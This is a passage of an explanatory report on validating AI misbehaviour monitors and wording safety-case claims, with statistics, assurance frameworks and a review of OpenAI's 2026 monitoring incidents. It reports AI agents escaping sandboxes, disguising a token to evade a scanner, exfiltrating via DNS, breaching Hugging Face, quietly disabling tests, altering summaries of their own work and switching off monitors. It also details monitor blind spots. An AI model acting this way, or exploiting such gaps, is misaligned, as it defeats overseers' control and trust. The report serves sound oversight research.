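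*HarvestBench* (2026), which measures whether models will give something up to avoid killing animals in a game, found a similar pattern. When researchers said only that the game was an evaluation, one Claude model's kill rate fell from 19% to 10% and another's did not change significantly. When they said they were scoring kills, both rates fell below 1%.

Models that did better in OpenAI's test still tended to do better in production. A developer could therefore use such a test to compare two versions of a model, but not to estimate how often either will misbehave. For example, if a model respects warnings in 50% of test cases and 80% of production cases, the test overstates the rate of violations by a factor of 2.5. Even the comparison is uncertain, because the study covers only six models and its test cases only approximately match real ones.

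The same difference can affect a monitor's recall. A monitor trained on staged cases might learn to treat any mention of a test as a sign of harm. If fewer harmful trajectories mention a test in deployment, the monitor's recall will be lower there, as in the earlier example where the mix of harmful cases changed.

More realistic tests should reduce the problem. OpenAI now takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for types of behaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of more than 1.5, this method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of challenging prompts. When a conversation involves tools, however, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and OpenAI says inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that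 the setting is artificial. Newer models may also recognise tests that earlier models did not.

Some evaluators already give good results little weight. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but, according to Transformer, said that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company intends to keep parallel lines of argument, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

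### What one trajectory can show

Even a perfectly representative test set would not help with harm that cannot be detected from a single trajectory. An agent that deliberately does poorly on a task may produce the same trajectory as an agent that lacks the skill, and the difference appears only when that trajectory is compared with a run in which the agent tries harder. Likewise, a polite answer that agrees with the user may be honest or may be flattery, depending on what the model would have said to a user with the opposite view.

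Xu uses total variation distance, which in the previous section limited how far recall could fall, to limit how well any monitor can separate harmful from harmless runs. The measure of performance is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. For the invented monitor, this is (90% + 99%) / 2 = 94.5%. If r is recall and f is the false alarm rate, then:

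Balanced accuracy = (r + 1 − f) / 2 = 1/2 + (r − f) / 2

By the same reasoning as before, r − f cannot exceed d, the total variation distance between harmful and harmless runs, so:

Balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + d / 2

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) states the same limit in terms of recall, which cannot exceed the false alarm rate plus d. The last column of the table gives this limit for a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate.

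| Distance between harmful and harmless runs | Highest possible balanced accuracy | Upper limit on recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

At a distance of 0, harmful and harmless runs look the same, so the monitor flags both equally often. A distance of 0.5 could mean that half of the harmful runs contain something that never occurs in harmless runs, while the other half are indistinguishable from harmless runs. At a distance of 1, the two kinds of run never look alike, so a perfect monitor is possible. If the invented monitor's measured rates are exact, the distance between the two populations must be at least 0.89.

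Xu tested nine language models against this limit on the rebuilt benchmark of leaked personal data. At a distance of 0, where a leaked value looks just as plausible as the user's own, all nine models performed at about chance, which is the best possible result. Longer transcripts didn't help. For seven of the models, accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% as Xu increased the length from 2 turns to 64.

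At a distance of 1, every leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked for this mismatch scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Much of this shortfall came from the models' instructions. When Xu added one sentence asking whether the value was of the right kind, the average for seven models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same sentence made almost no difference at a distance of 0, where the transcript contained nothing to find.

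Asking the models to imagine a second run did not supply the missing information either. Their accuracy was 50.4%, and the value they generated matched the true one only 1.2% of the time. With a real second run and a rule for comparing the two, their accuracy averaged 90.0%. When Xu offered "cannot verify" as an answer to undecidable cases, the models chose it only 12.6% of the time.

The limit at a distance of 0 applies to any monitor, however capable. The shortfall at a distance of 1 is less general, because Xu's data are mostly synthetic, the models include older ones such as GPT-4o, and one extra sentence changed the result substantially. Xu measured only privacy leaks and flattery, and describes deliberate underperformance and test awareness as analogies. Nobody knows the distance for those two behaviours in real agents. A developer who claims a monitor detects them from single trajectories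 therefore needs to explain what in the trajectory would reveal them.

### How far visible reasoning can be relied on

Giving a monitor more information can increase but never reduce the distance between harmful and harmless runs. For many current models, the most useful addition is the visible reasoning they write while working out what to do, because it may differ greatly between two runs with identical actions.

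There is good evidence that current models often reveal misbehaviour in their reasoning. According to Forkast, the UK AI Security Institute found that monitors that read the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were significantly more reliable than those that read only its actions. In 76% of the runs in which the model actively continued sabotage, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not disclose it. Some of the coding agents in Zhang's study reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them. Smith and colleagues suggest this is because current models struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down.

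However, reasoning that reveals nothing is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues treat the share of runs in which a model mentions being tested as a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because a model can recognise one without writing that down. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable way to map what a model represents internally onto what it writes and then does.

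Labelling trajectories by the model's reasoning can also inflate measured recall, much as failing to recognise harm does. If a model deceives without writing down its intent, reviewers who go by its reasoning will label the trajectory honest, so missing it doesn't lower the monitor's measured recall. Smith and colleagues point out that such labels can't show whether a detector catches deception in general or only deception that the model puts into words.

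OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, and found that it increased during some capabilities training for o3 and newer models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, argue that researchers can still study this behaviour directly in current models. This may not be possible with later models. GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on OpenAI's documentation. Transformer quotes OpenAI admitting that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

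A developer can measure how much a monitor depends on a model's reasoning by running it on the same harmful trajectories with the reasoning removed. If a hypothetical monitor catches 180 of 200 trajectories with the reasoning and 120 without it, recall could fall from 90% to 60% when a new model's reasoning doesn't reveal its intentions. Recall could fall further if the new model's reasoning makes harmful actions look innocent, and removing the reasoning doesn't test for that.

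## Wording a claim the evidence supports

The hypothetical monitor's 90% recall depends on the model the agents use, the mix of harms, the threshold and the reviewers' labels. A developer who reports the figure without these conditions claims more than the test showed. Including them makes the claim longer and narrower, but lets readers check whether it still applies.

### Gao's contract for monitor claims

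Gao's audit found that some probes with a high AUROC made poor alarms. He proposes that every claim about an activation probe specify eight things, which he calls an "Operational Validity Contract". The list also works for other kinds of monitor, and the last column applies it to the invented monitor.

| Field | What the developer specifies | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the score should indicate, such as a property of the input or the agent's future behaviour | Unauthorised harm, such as copying credentials or deleting data |
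| Observability | What a monitor without access to activations could read at the same moment | Messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and results so far |
| Identity | Which cases count as the same, so that none appears in both training and testing | All variants of one incident |
| Timing | When the monitor produces its score, relative to the action | After each tool call |
| Unit | What a single alarm applies to | One trajectory |
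| Comparator | The baseline monitor, with its data and computing power | A text classifier trained on the same examples |
| Calibration | The separate cases and the rule that set the threshold | Harmless trajectories from an earlier month; flag at most 1% |
| Cost | Delay, memory, reviewers' time and losses from interventions | Half an hour of review per alarm |

In Gao's view, these fields determine what the claim means. If the developer changes one, applying the old result requires a further assumption. For example, recall measured at the end of each run does not show how often the monitor raises an alarm before the harm occurs.

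Gao distinguishes three levels of claim, each of which also requires the evidence for the levels before it:

- The information is accessible. A probe that the developer fixed before the test ranks new cases well, for example by AUROC.
- The probe has predictive value. It improves on a competitive baseline that uses only observable information from the same moment, and the interval for the improvement excludes zero after allowing for related cases.
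- The alarm policy is valid. The developer has a rule for turning scores into alarms, a threshold set on separate cases, a false alarm rate within its limit, sufficient recall on enough positive cases, a check that calibration and test cases match, and a statement of costs.

Gao calls the predictive value "restricted" because a model computes its activations from its input. Someone with the whole input and unlimited skill could work out everything a probe reads from those activations, so a probe that beats a baseline shows only that the baseline failed to extract the information.

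A small program assigns each claim the highest level that its evidence supports. It placed two of Gao's four tasks at the level of predictive value and two at accessible information. If the contract is incomplete, the program rates the claim invalid. The invented developer's validation report includes no comparator or costs, so the program would rate its claim invalid until the developer added them.

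The requirement to beat a baseline is stricter than a safety case needs. Under Gao's rules, a probe with 99% recall and very few false alarms would stay at the lowest level if a text classifier did equally well. This requirement makes sense in a study of whether activations add anything, but a safety case depends on how much harm the monitor detects, whether or not another monitor could detect it too.

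In other ways, the contract covers less than a safety case. Gao writes that it is "not a general evaluation schema, safety case, or deployment authorization" and treats the benefit of intervening as a separate question. A valid alarm policy does not show that the monitor reads all relevant activity, that staff respond in time or that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Common overstatements

Many overstatements replace the figure the developer measured with a stronger one that sounds similar. The last column gives the premises that would justify each claim.

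| Evidence | Overstatement | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| Recall is 90% | Monitoring removes 90% of the risk | The monitor reads all relevant activity, staff always stop the agent in time, and missed harms are no worse than caught ones |
| Precision is 98.9% | The monitor catches nearly all harm | The monitor misses few harmful cases compared with the number it catches |
| The monitor agrees with reviewers on 98% of cases | The monitor detects harm with 98% accuracy | The reviewers are right, and agreement is as high on harmful cases as on harmless ones |
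| AUROC is 0.92 | The monitor is a reliable alarm | At the chosen threshold, recall is high enough and false alarms are few enough |
| The monitor missed 20 of 200 cases | It misses at most 10% of harm | The true miss rate is no higher than the measured one |
| Staff confirmed no alarms this month | The agents did no harm this month | The monitor reads everything and detects every kind of harm that might occur |

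The premise about severity can matter as much as recall. Suppose the monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful trajectories and staff stop all 90, but each of the 10 missed ones does ten times as much damage as a caught one would have done. Monitoring then prevents 90 of 190 units of damage, or about 47%.

Claiming "at most 10%" presents the measured rate as an upper limit. A measured rate is about as likely to be too low as too high, so the claim has roughly even odds of being false even if deployment matches the test. The 95% interval supports a claim of "at most 15%".

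What a developer can conclude from a month without confirmed alarms depends on the monitor's recall for each kind of harm. If the monitor catches 90% of cases of one kind, two cases would both escape only 1% of the time, so the developer can be fairly confident that there was at most one. If it catches only 5% of another kind, there could easily have been dozens of cases, and at the 95% confidence level, catching none is consistent with up to 58.

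### Rewriting the claim

Suppose the invented developer writes in its safety case, "Our validated monitor catches 90% of harmful behaviour." The sentence omits the monitor's version, the threshold and the agents used in the test. "Catches" could mean that the monitor flags harmful behaviour or that staff stop it. "Harmful behaviour" includes kinds of harm that the test did not.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) corrects a similar claim about software. "Passed N tests" is true of unreliable systems as well as reliable ones, because almost any system eventually passes N tests if failures along the way don't count. The paper replaces it with "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures", which an unreliable system is much less likely to achieve.

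The developer's claim needs more changes. This rewording uses invented version numbers and assumes the earlier example's mix of 180 openly destructive cases and 20 cases of disguised data theft.

> Monitor 2.1, with its alarm threshold at 0.80, flagged 180 of 200 harmful test trajectories (90%; 95% interval 85% to 94%) and 2 of 200 harmless ones (1%; 95% interval 0.1% to 3.6%). A trajectory counted as flagged if the monitor raised an alarm at any point in it. Agents running model 4.2 with the standard tools produced the trajectories in separately designed tasks, and human reviewers labelled them. The developer expects the monitor to flag at least 85% of harmful trajectories from these agents in deployment, provided that the mix of harms is the same as in the test. The monitor flagged only 9 of 20 trajectories in which an agent stole data through steps that each looked harmless, so recall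 will be lower if such theft becomes more common. The claim does not cover agents that deliberately avoid detection, harm spread over several trajectories, activity that the monitor does not read, or whether staff respond in time. It expires after six months, or as soon as the developer changes the agents' model or tools, the log format, the monitor or its threshold. The developer will withdraw it earlier if the monitor fails two consecutive tests on planted cases.

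A summary for general readers can be much shorter and still accurate: "In tests with model 4.2, the monitor flagged 180 of 200 harmful runs." The past tense and the counts show that this is a test result.

The developer could also exclude disguised theft from the claim. The monitor caught 171 of the 180 openly destructive cases, with an interval of about 91% to 98%, which would support a claim of at least 90% recall on those cases. But the agents could still steal data, so the safety case would need another safeguard against theft. Readers would also need to know that the developer chose this exclusion after seeing the results, because leaving out the cases a monitor handles worst raises its recall.

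### Defeaters and the evidence that answers them

Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, Assurance 2.0, makes the search for defeaters a documented part of the safety case, much as engineers keep a log of hazards. A claim meets its standard when no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. The developer may leave some doubts in place, but must know about them, examine them and deliberately accept them.

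Most defeaters for the rewritten claim undercut it rather than rebut it.

| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| The developer chose the threshold after seeing the test results | A dated record that the threshold came from separate cases |
| The deployed monitor differs from the tested one | Version logs, and identical verdicts when the live system processes the stored test trajectories |
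| The test tasks do not resemble real misbehaviour | Similar recall on incidents that staff found without the monitor |
| The agents recognised the tests and behaved differently | Similar recall in tests built from real production tasks |
| The reviewers and the monitor overlook the same harm | High recall on planted cases, whose labels do not depend on reviewers |
| Disguised theft has become more common | The types of harm found in random audits and confirmed alarms |
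| The agents now write down less of their reasoning | Similar recall on the same trajectories with the reasoning removed |

The list could be incomplete, so under Assurance 2.0 the developer needs a further claim, with its own evidence, that the list covers every relevant doubt. If that evidence isn't available yet, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an unsupported claim that something is missing, as a reminder of the gap.

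A separate team can help by building a countercase, a safety case for the opposite conclusion. The team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Bloomfield and colleagues used a less formal method for their templates, with two workshops where officials and outside experts looked for defeaters.

Evidence answers a defeater only if it would probably look different were the defeater true. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true and if it were false. One measure that they describe, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

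Weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The weight is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for evidence that fits both possibilities equally well, and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose the developer wants to know whether the monitor's recall is still 90% or has fallen to 65%. To pass the earlier retest, the monitor must catch at least 25 of 30 cases. A monitor with 90% recall passes about 93% of the time, and one with 65% recall passes about 2% of the time. A pass therefore has a weight of (0.93 − 0.02) / (0.93 + 0.02), or 0.96. The monthly number of alarms hardly changes when recall falls, so a month with a normal number of alarms has a weight of almost 0.

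Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating the weight, because rough judgements such as "low" and "high" often reveal the problem. In their example, engineers thoroughly validated a tool that checks whether software test results are correct, but they used the previous version of the software. If the requirements have since changed, the earlier results don't show whether the tool works for the new ones, and the evidence may be worthless. The same doubt applies to a monitor validated on an earlier model, since a model update can halve a probe's recall.

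### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement linked to a particular safety claim, with a limit beyond which the claim no longer holds. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) reports that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires developers to use these indicators to record possible violations of their claims. It adds that earlier work did not explicitly argue how this monitoring keeps a safety case valid. A developer should therefore explain why each limit would reveal a false claim.

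For the rewritten claim, one indicator could be a monthly repeat of the 30-case test, with new planted cases each time. A monitor that still has 90% recall would rarely fail the test in any one month, but would have about a 60% chance of failing at least once in a year. A developer who withdrew the claim after a single failure would probably withdraw a true claim within the year, and might start to ignore the indicator.

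The developer could instead suspend the claim after one failed test, immediately check the monitor on 30 more cases, and withdraw the claim if the monitor fails again. The chance of wrongly withdrawing it in a year would then be about 6%. If recall had fallen to 65%, the developer would still withdraw the claim after the two tests about 95% of the time.

Another indicator could be the number of missed harmful trajectories that staff discover by other means, such as customer complaints. Suppose staff confirm 90 correct alarms in a month and discover 16 misses. That month's recall was at most 90 / 106, or 84.9%, however many other misses remain undiscovered. This contradicts the claim of at least 85%, although one such month could be due to chance. Finding few misses would not confirm the claim, because staff may not have noticed others.

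Withdrawing a claim affects every other claim that relies on the same recall figure, including any estimate of unstopped events. Lee and colleagues propose linking safety claims to live metrics, which would help a developer identify the affected claims quickly. The developer should also choose a fallback before the claim fails.

### The Nimrod Review and confirmation bias

A safety case can contain a well-worded claim even when its writers treat the case as a formality. In September 2006, Britain's Royal Air Force lost the Nimrod aircraft XV230 in Afghanistan. The Nimrod fleet had a recent safety case, which the 2009 Nimrod Review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called "a lamentable job from start to finish".

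The Haddon-Cave Review found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An AI developer could make the same mistake about agents that have run for a year without a known incident. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* includes long extracts from the review.

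In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the military's use of safety cases had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He criticised the safety cases for being too long, using obscure language and assuming from the start that the system was safe, among other faults. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a similar "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

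The review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Some AI researchers have nevertheless suggested that developers review risk cases alongside safety cases.

Leveson (2016), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, observes that certifiers differ greatly in how they decide whether a risk is acceptable and in what evidence they require. She is probably the best-known critic of safety cases, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* puts confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and regulators who read the argument may then adopt the same view instead of challenging it.

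Some engineers doubt that safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the people who certify civil aircraft would be any less prone to it. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saw no systematic difference between the two approaches and knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both. These replies rest on personal experience and suggest at most that other methods share the problem. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

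In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support the method but accept part of the criticism. They consider confirmation bias a credible risk and say there is only poor evidence that safety cases improve safety. They argue that safety cases should be judged by whether they work better than the alternatives, such as detailed standards that engineers must follow, and that researchers have hardly tested this.

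Habli and his co-authors reject other criticisms because the critics assume that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. That defence is weaker for frontier AI, where safety cases do concentrate on release, a practice that Feakins and colleagues (including Habli) object to. By release, the developer has spent heavily on the model and has strong reasons to want a favourable conclusion.

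AI safety researchers also disagree about this. Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt's objection that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply fits the rewritten monitoring claim only if the developer looks for defeaters before deciding whether to release the model, when an unanswered defeater could still change the decision.

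Assurance 2.0 is partly a response to confirmation bias, since it requires an active search for reasons the argument might fail. Bloomfield and Rushby report some success in training engineers and managers, but no measurements of whether the method reduces bias.

### Putting a number on confidence

Researchers have proposed ways to calculate how confident a reader should be in a whole safety case by assigning a number to each piece of evidence and combining the numbers. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve such techniques for NASA. Graydon and Holloway changed the original examples slightly and found implausible results for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for this test.

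Some techniques for rating the support for a safety claim let strong evidence on most points hide a failure on another. In one example with 21 hazards, such a technique rated the support at 0.801 out of 1. The rating fell only to 0.765 when almost nothing supported the claim that engineers had eliminated one of the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway then counted 19 of the other hazards as one, the rating fell to 0.079, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed.

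Another technique gave 86% confidence that a system was safe, even though the analyst had only 0.1% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. With 99.9% confidence in the list, the result was 90%.

Graydon and Holloway argue that the burden of proof lies with those who propose a technique, and that nobody has shown that typical analysts get trustworthy results. Precise numbers may also lead readers to trust an assessment more than they should. Graydon and Holloway do not claim that the underlying probability theory is wrong.

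Bloomfield and Rushby avoid some of these problems by judging whether an argument is sound before calculating confidence. They also combine confidence more cautiously. If the claims are independent, they multiply the confidence in each, and otherwise they can add up the doubts. Suppose the developer has 95% confidence in the answers to six of the seven defeaters in the table but only 5% in the seventh. A simple average gives 82%, which makes the failure hard to see, whereas multiplication gives about 4%.

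The product still depends on how the developer divides up the argument. Seven answers at 95% each give 70%. If the developer splits one defeater into two and assigns 95% to each, the product falls to 66%, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby expect Graydon and Holloway's findings not to apply to Assurance 2.0. But they accept that the absolute values their method produces for higher-level claims mean little, and recommend using them only for comparison. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which builds on Assurance 2.0, likewise states that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement".

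This objection applies to a statement such as "we are 70% confident that monitoring keeps the agents safe", which combines several expert judgements. It does not apply to the monitor's recall, because 180 out of 200 is a count and its interval follows from the size of the test.

Such judgements can still help a developer decide what to test next. Suppose the developer has 30% doubt that the test tasks resemble real misbehaviour and 5% doubt about each of the other six answers, for a total of up to 60%. Halving the largest doubt would lower the total by 15 percentage points, while removing any of the others would lower it by only 5. The developer should therefore look for real incidents before refining anything else, and the same would be true if the largest doubt were 20% or 40%.

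## Monitoring claims developers have published

In 2026, OpenAI published several accounts of how well its monitors catch misbehaving agents. Most of the evidence in them comes from single incidents and small sets of known failures, so readers can't calculate a recall figure from it.

### Cases that employees had already reported

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitor for its internal coding agents had flagged every case of misbehaviour that employees had reported. Employees can notice cases that a monitor misses, so this is better evidence about recall than a count of alerts.

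The strength of a perfect detection result as evidence depends partly on the number of cases. If employees had reported 10 independent cases and the monitor had caught them all, its miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. With 30 cases, the limit would be about 10%.

Both limits apply only to misbehaviour that employees notice. Suppose the invented developer's staff would notice 40 of the month's 100 harmful trajectories, and the monitor flags all 40 of those but only 30 of the other 60. It would flag every case that staff reported, but its recall would be 70%. Staff will probably complain if an agent deletes a colleague's files, but they may not notice if it quietly copies a credential. The March result therefore supports a claim about misbehaviour obvious enough for users to report. To extend the claim to less obvious misbehaviour, OpenAI would need evidence that the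 monitor catches that too, such as results on planted cases.

### The July replay of earlier failures

In July, OpenAI described problems with a model it had trained to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, someone told the model to post its results only in Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an authentication token. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

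OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory instead of single actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a "small set" of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low-severity and then restored limited access.

The replay supports the claim that the new safeguards work better than the old ones on these cases, but OpenAI published no catch rate. The cases were also not new to OpenAI, which had used observed failures to design its new evaluations and safeguards, so success on similar failures is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

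Another limitation of replays, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that the model does not always repeat its misbehaviour, because its output is partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. Suppose a developer replays 20 failures, the model misbehaves in 12 of the replays and the monitor flags 10 of those. Recall is 10 out of 12, or 83%, and the other eight replays provide no evidence about whether the monitor would have caught the original failures.

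The claim about severity deserves as much scrutiny as the catch rate. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model tried and failed to log into other employees' computing environments. OpenAI counted both as minor. A reviewer who judged the first case by what the command could have done might disagree. If a safety case relies on missed harms being minor, it should state the rule for judging severity, and preferably someone outside the project should apply that rule.

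OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. That statement covers only the redeployed model and only monitored activity.

### The Hugging Face replay and the September detection

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. According to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, they escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym and coordinated through a message board they had improvised in a package manager. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

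OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the monitoring system the company expanded after the incident. OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with the new monitors running. Diario TI reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the replay.

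The replay is good evidence that the new system would have raised an alarm in time during this incident, but it is only one success in one attempt as evidence of recall. The many agents' actions belonged to one connected incident, so they count much like rewordings of a single attack. A monitor that caught only 5% of such incidents would still have one chance in 20 of catching this one.

OpenAI also ran the test after it had studied the incident and improved its safeguards, so the engineers knew what had gone wrong even if nobody tuned the monitors to this case. The recorded agents couldn't react to the new monitors, whereas live agents might hide their activity or move faster. A 30-minute delay left plenty of time in this incident because the damage took more than 30 hours, but it would be too long if an agent needed only ten minutes.

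In September, during an OpenAI training run, a model used DNS queries, which computers normally send to look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its frontier models while it strengthened containment.

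This is stronger evidence than the replay, because the incident was new and the whole chain from detection to human response worked. It still can't establish recall, because OpenAI learned of the escape from the monitor, and one detection doesn't show how many other escapes the monitor missed. The alarm also came after the model had got out, so the monitor limited the escape but did not prevent it.

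Published incidents don't give a base rate either. When OpenAI released six more incident reports, it warned that they "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. One report mentions 27 instances in which a model altered summaries of its own work. Readers can't tell whether this behaviour is rare or common without the number of trajectories searched and an estimate of how many instances were missed. The formula for unstopped events requires the same information.

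### What the random 5% can check

For sensitive workloads, the October system adds a fourth layer to the probes, language-model reviewer and investigative agent described earlier. This layer compares the monitored agent's transcript with network logs and other technical records before it alerts a person. The comparison can help detect harm that leaves few signs in a transcript, since the logs may show an unexpected network connection that the agent never mentions. But the fourth layer receives only cases that earlier layers have passed on.

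A random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag also goes to the language-model reviewer. OpenAI does this because it is still studying whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. Unlike the human audits considered earlier, this check uses another monitor to decide what counts as a miss. If the reviewer misses half of the harmful activity in the sample, the probes appear to miss half as much as they really do. The check also can't reveal kinds of harmful activity that both the probes and the reviewer miss.

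The 5% sample also leaves out some of the most important activity, because OpenAI does not use the probes on frontier reinforcement learning runs or, NDTV Profit reports, on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI therefore cannot use the sample to learn about misses in either. The company needs other methods to find the reviewer's own misses, and its October publication lists audits of current internal traffic, red-teaming, and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

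According to Diario TI, OpenAI does not publish detection rates from these tests. It reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI concedes that part of the difference arises because it optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol. The result may help the company choose a monitor, but it does not show how many cases the best one misses, which a safety case needs.

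OpenAI also tries to avoid teaching its models to hide misbehaviour. If training penalises a model whenever its reasoning reveals cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. When a monitor flags a training sample, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. This helps keep signs of harm visible, but doesn't guarantee that they will be. OpenAI says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

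### How much activity the monitors read

The July incident began in evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active. Coverage of that activity was zero, so better detection alone would not have caught the incident, regardless of the monitors' recall elsewhere.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in July and August. They assessed the system as it was up to 21 July, before the main expansion. For GPT-5.5 and more capable models, they estimated that the system was set up to cover only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If harm were spread evenly across that traffic, a monitor with 90% recall on the traffic it covered would have flagged between 68% and 85% of the harm.

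Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the monitor did not check the points at which an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone its review indefinitely by continuing to work. Users' software also controlled two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents.

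The delayed reviews are a good reason to doubt that harm was spread evenly across traffic. The monitor checked least often the agents that worked longest without a break, and OpenAI argues in its July account that long-running models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Coverage of all traffic could therefore be higher than coverage of the harmful part.

OpenAI extended its monitoring in several steps. Help Net Security describes the August changes, Diario TI describes the October system, and OpenAI describes where its monitoring stood in November.

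| Date | What OpenAI monitored | What remained outside |
|---|---|---|
| Before the July incident | High-risk internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning | The cybersecurity evaluations in which the incident began |
| August | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol; later, all use of Astra with tools | Other use of models below Astra |
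| 29 October | Every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and environment with tools, for models at least as capable as Astra; all internal Codex traffic | Some activity of less capable models |
| 18 November | All internal deployments of frontier models that use tools | Some external deployments |

A coverage claim such as "all internal deployments that use tools" still needs evidence, because the company can count only the deployments it knows about. OpenAI's agents have interfered with monitoring, in several cases by launching new workloads with the monitor switched off.

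OpenAI monitors customers' use more narrowly than its own internal use. It applies a version of its internal monitoring system when customers use its most capable cyber models with tools. Diario TI reports that this monitoring covers requests made through the Responses API but not the Chat Completions API. Agreements not to retain customers' data can also limit how much context the monitor sees. These limits may be reasonable for privacy or technical reasons, but they mean that results from internal monitoring do not carry over to customers' agents.

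### Whether an alarm leads to action

OpenAI's response times look good in the September case, but other workloads have less protection. Diario TI reports that OpenAI gets too many false alarms to page staff around the clock for everything. Only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. Paging for other traffic is limited to working hours, and OpenAI has turned it off for internal Codex traffic.

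Low precision thus weakens a later step in the safety argument. Suppose an evaluation triggers an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday, nothing pauses the evaluation automatically, and staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. In the replay of the July incident, the warning came a little over 30 hours before the breach, so staff on that schedule would have read it too late. The claim that the alert would have given staff time to intervene therefore assumes that somebody was on duty or that software would have paused the evaluation.

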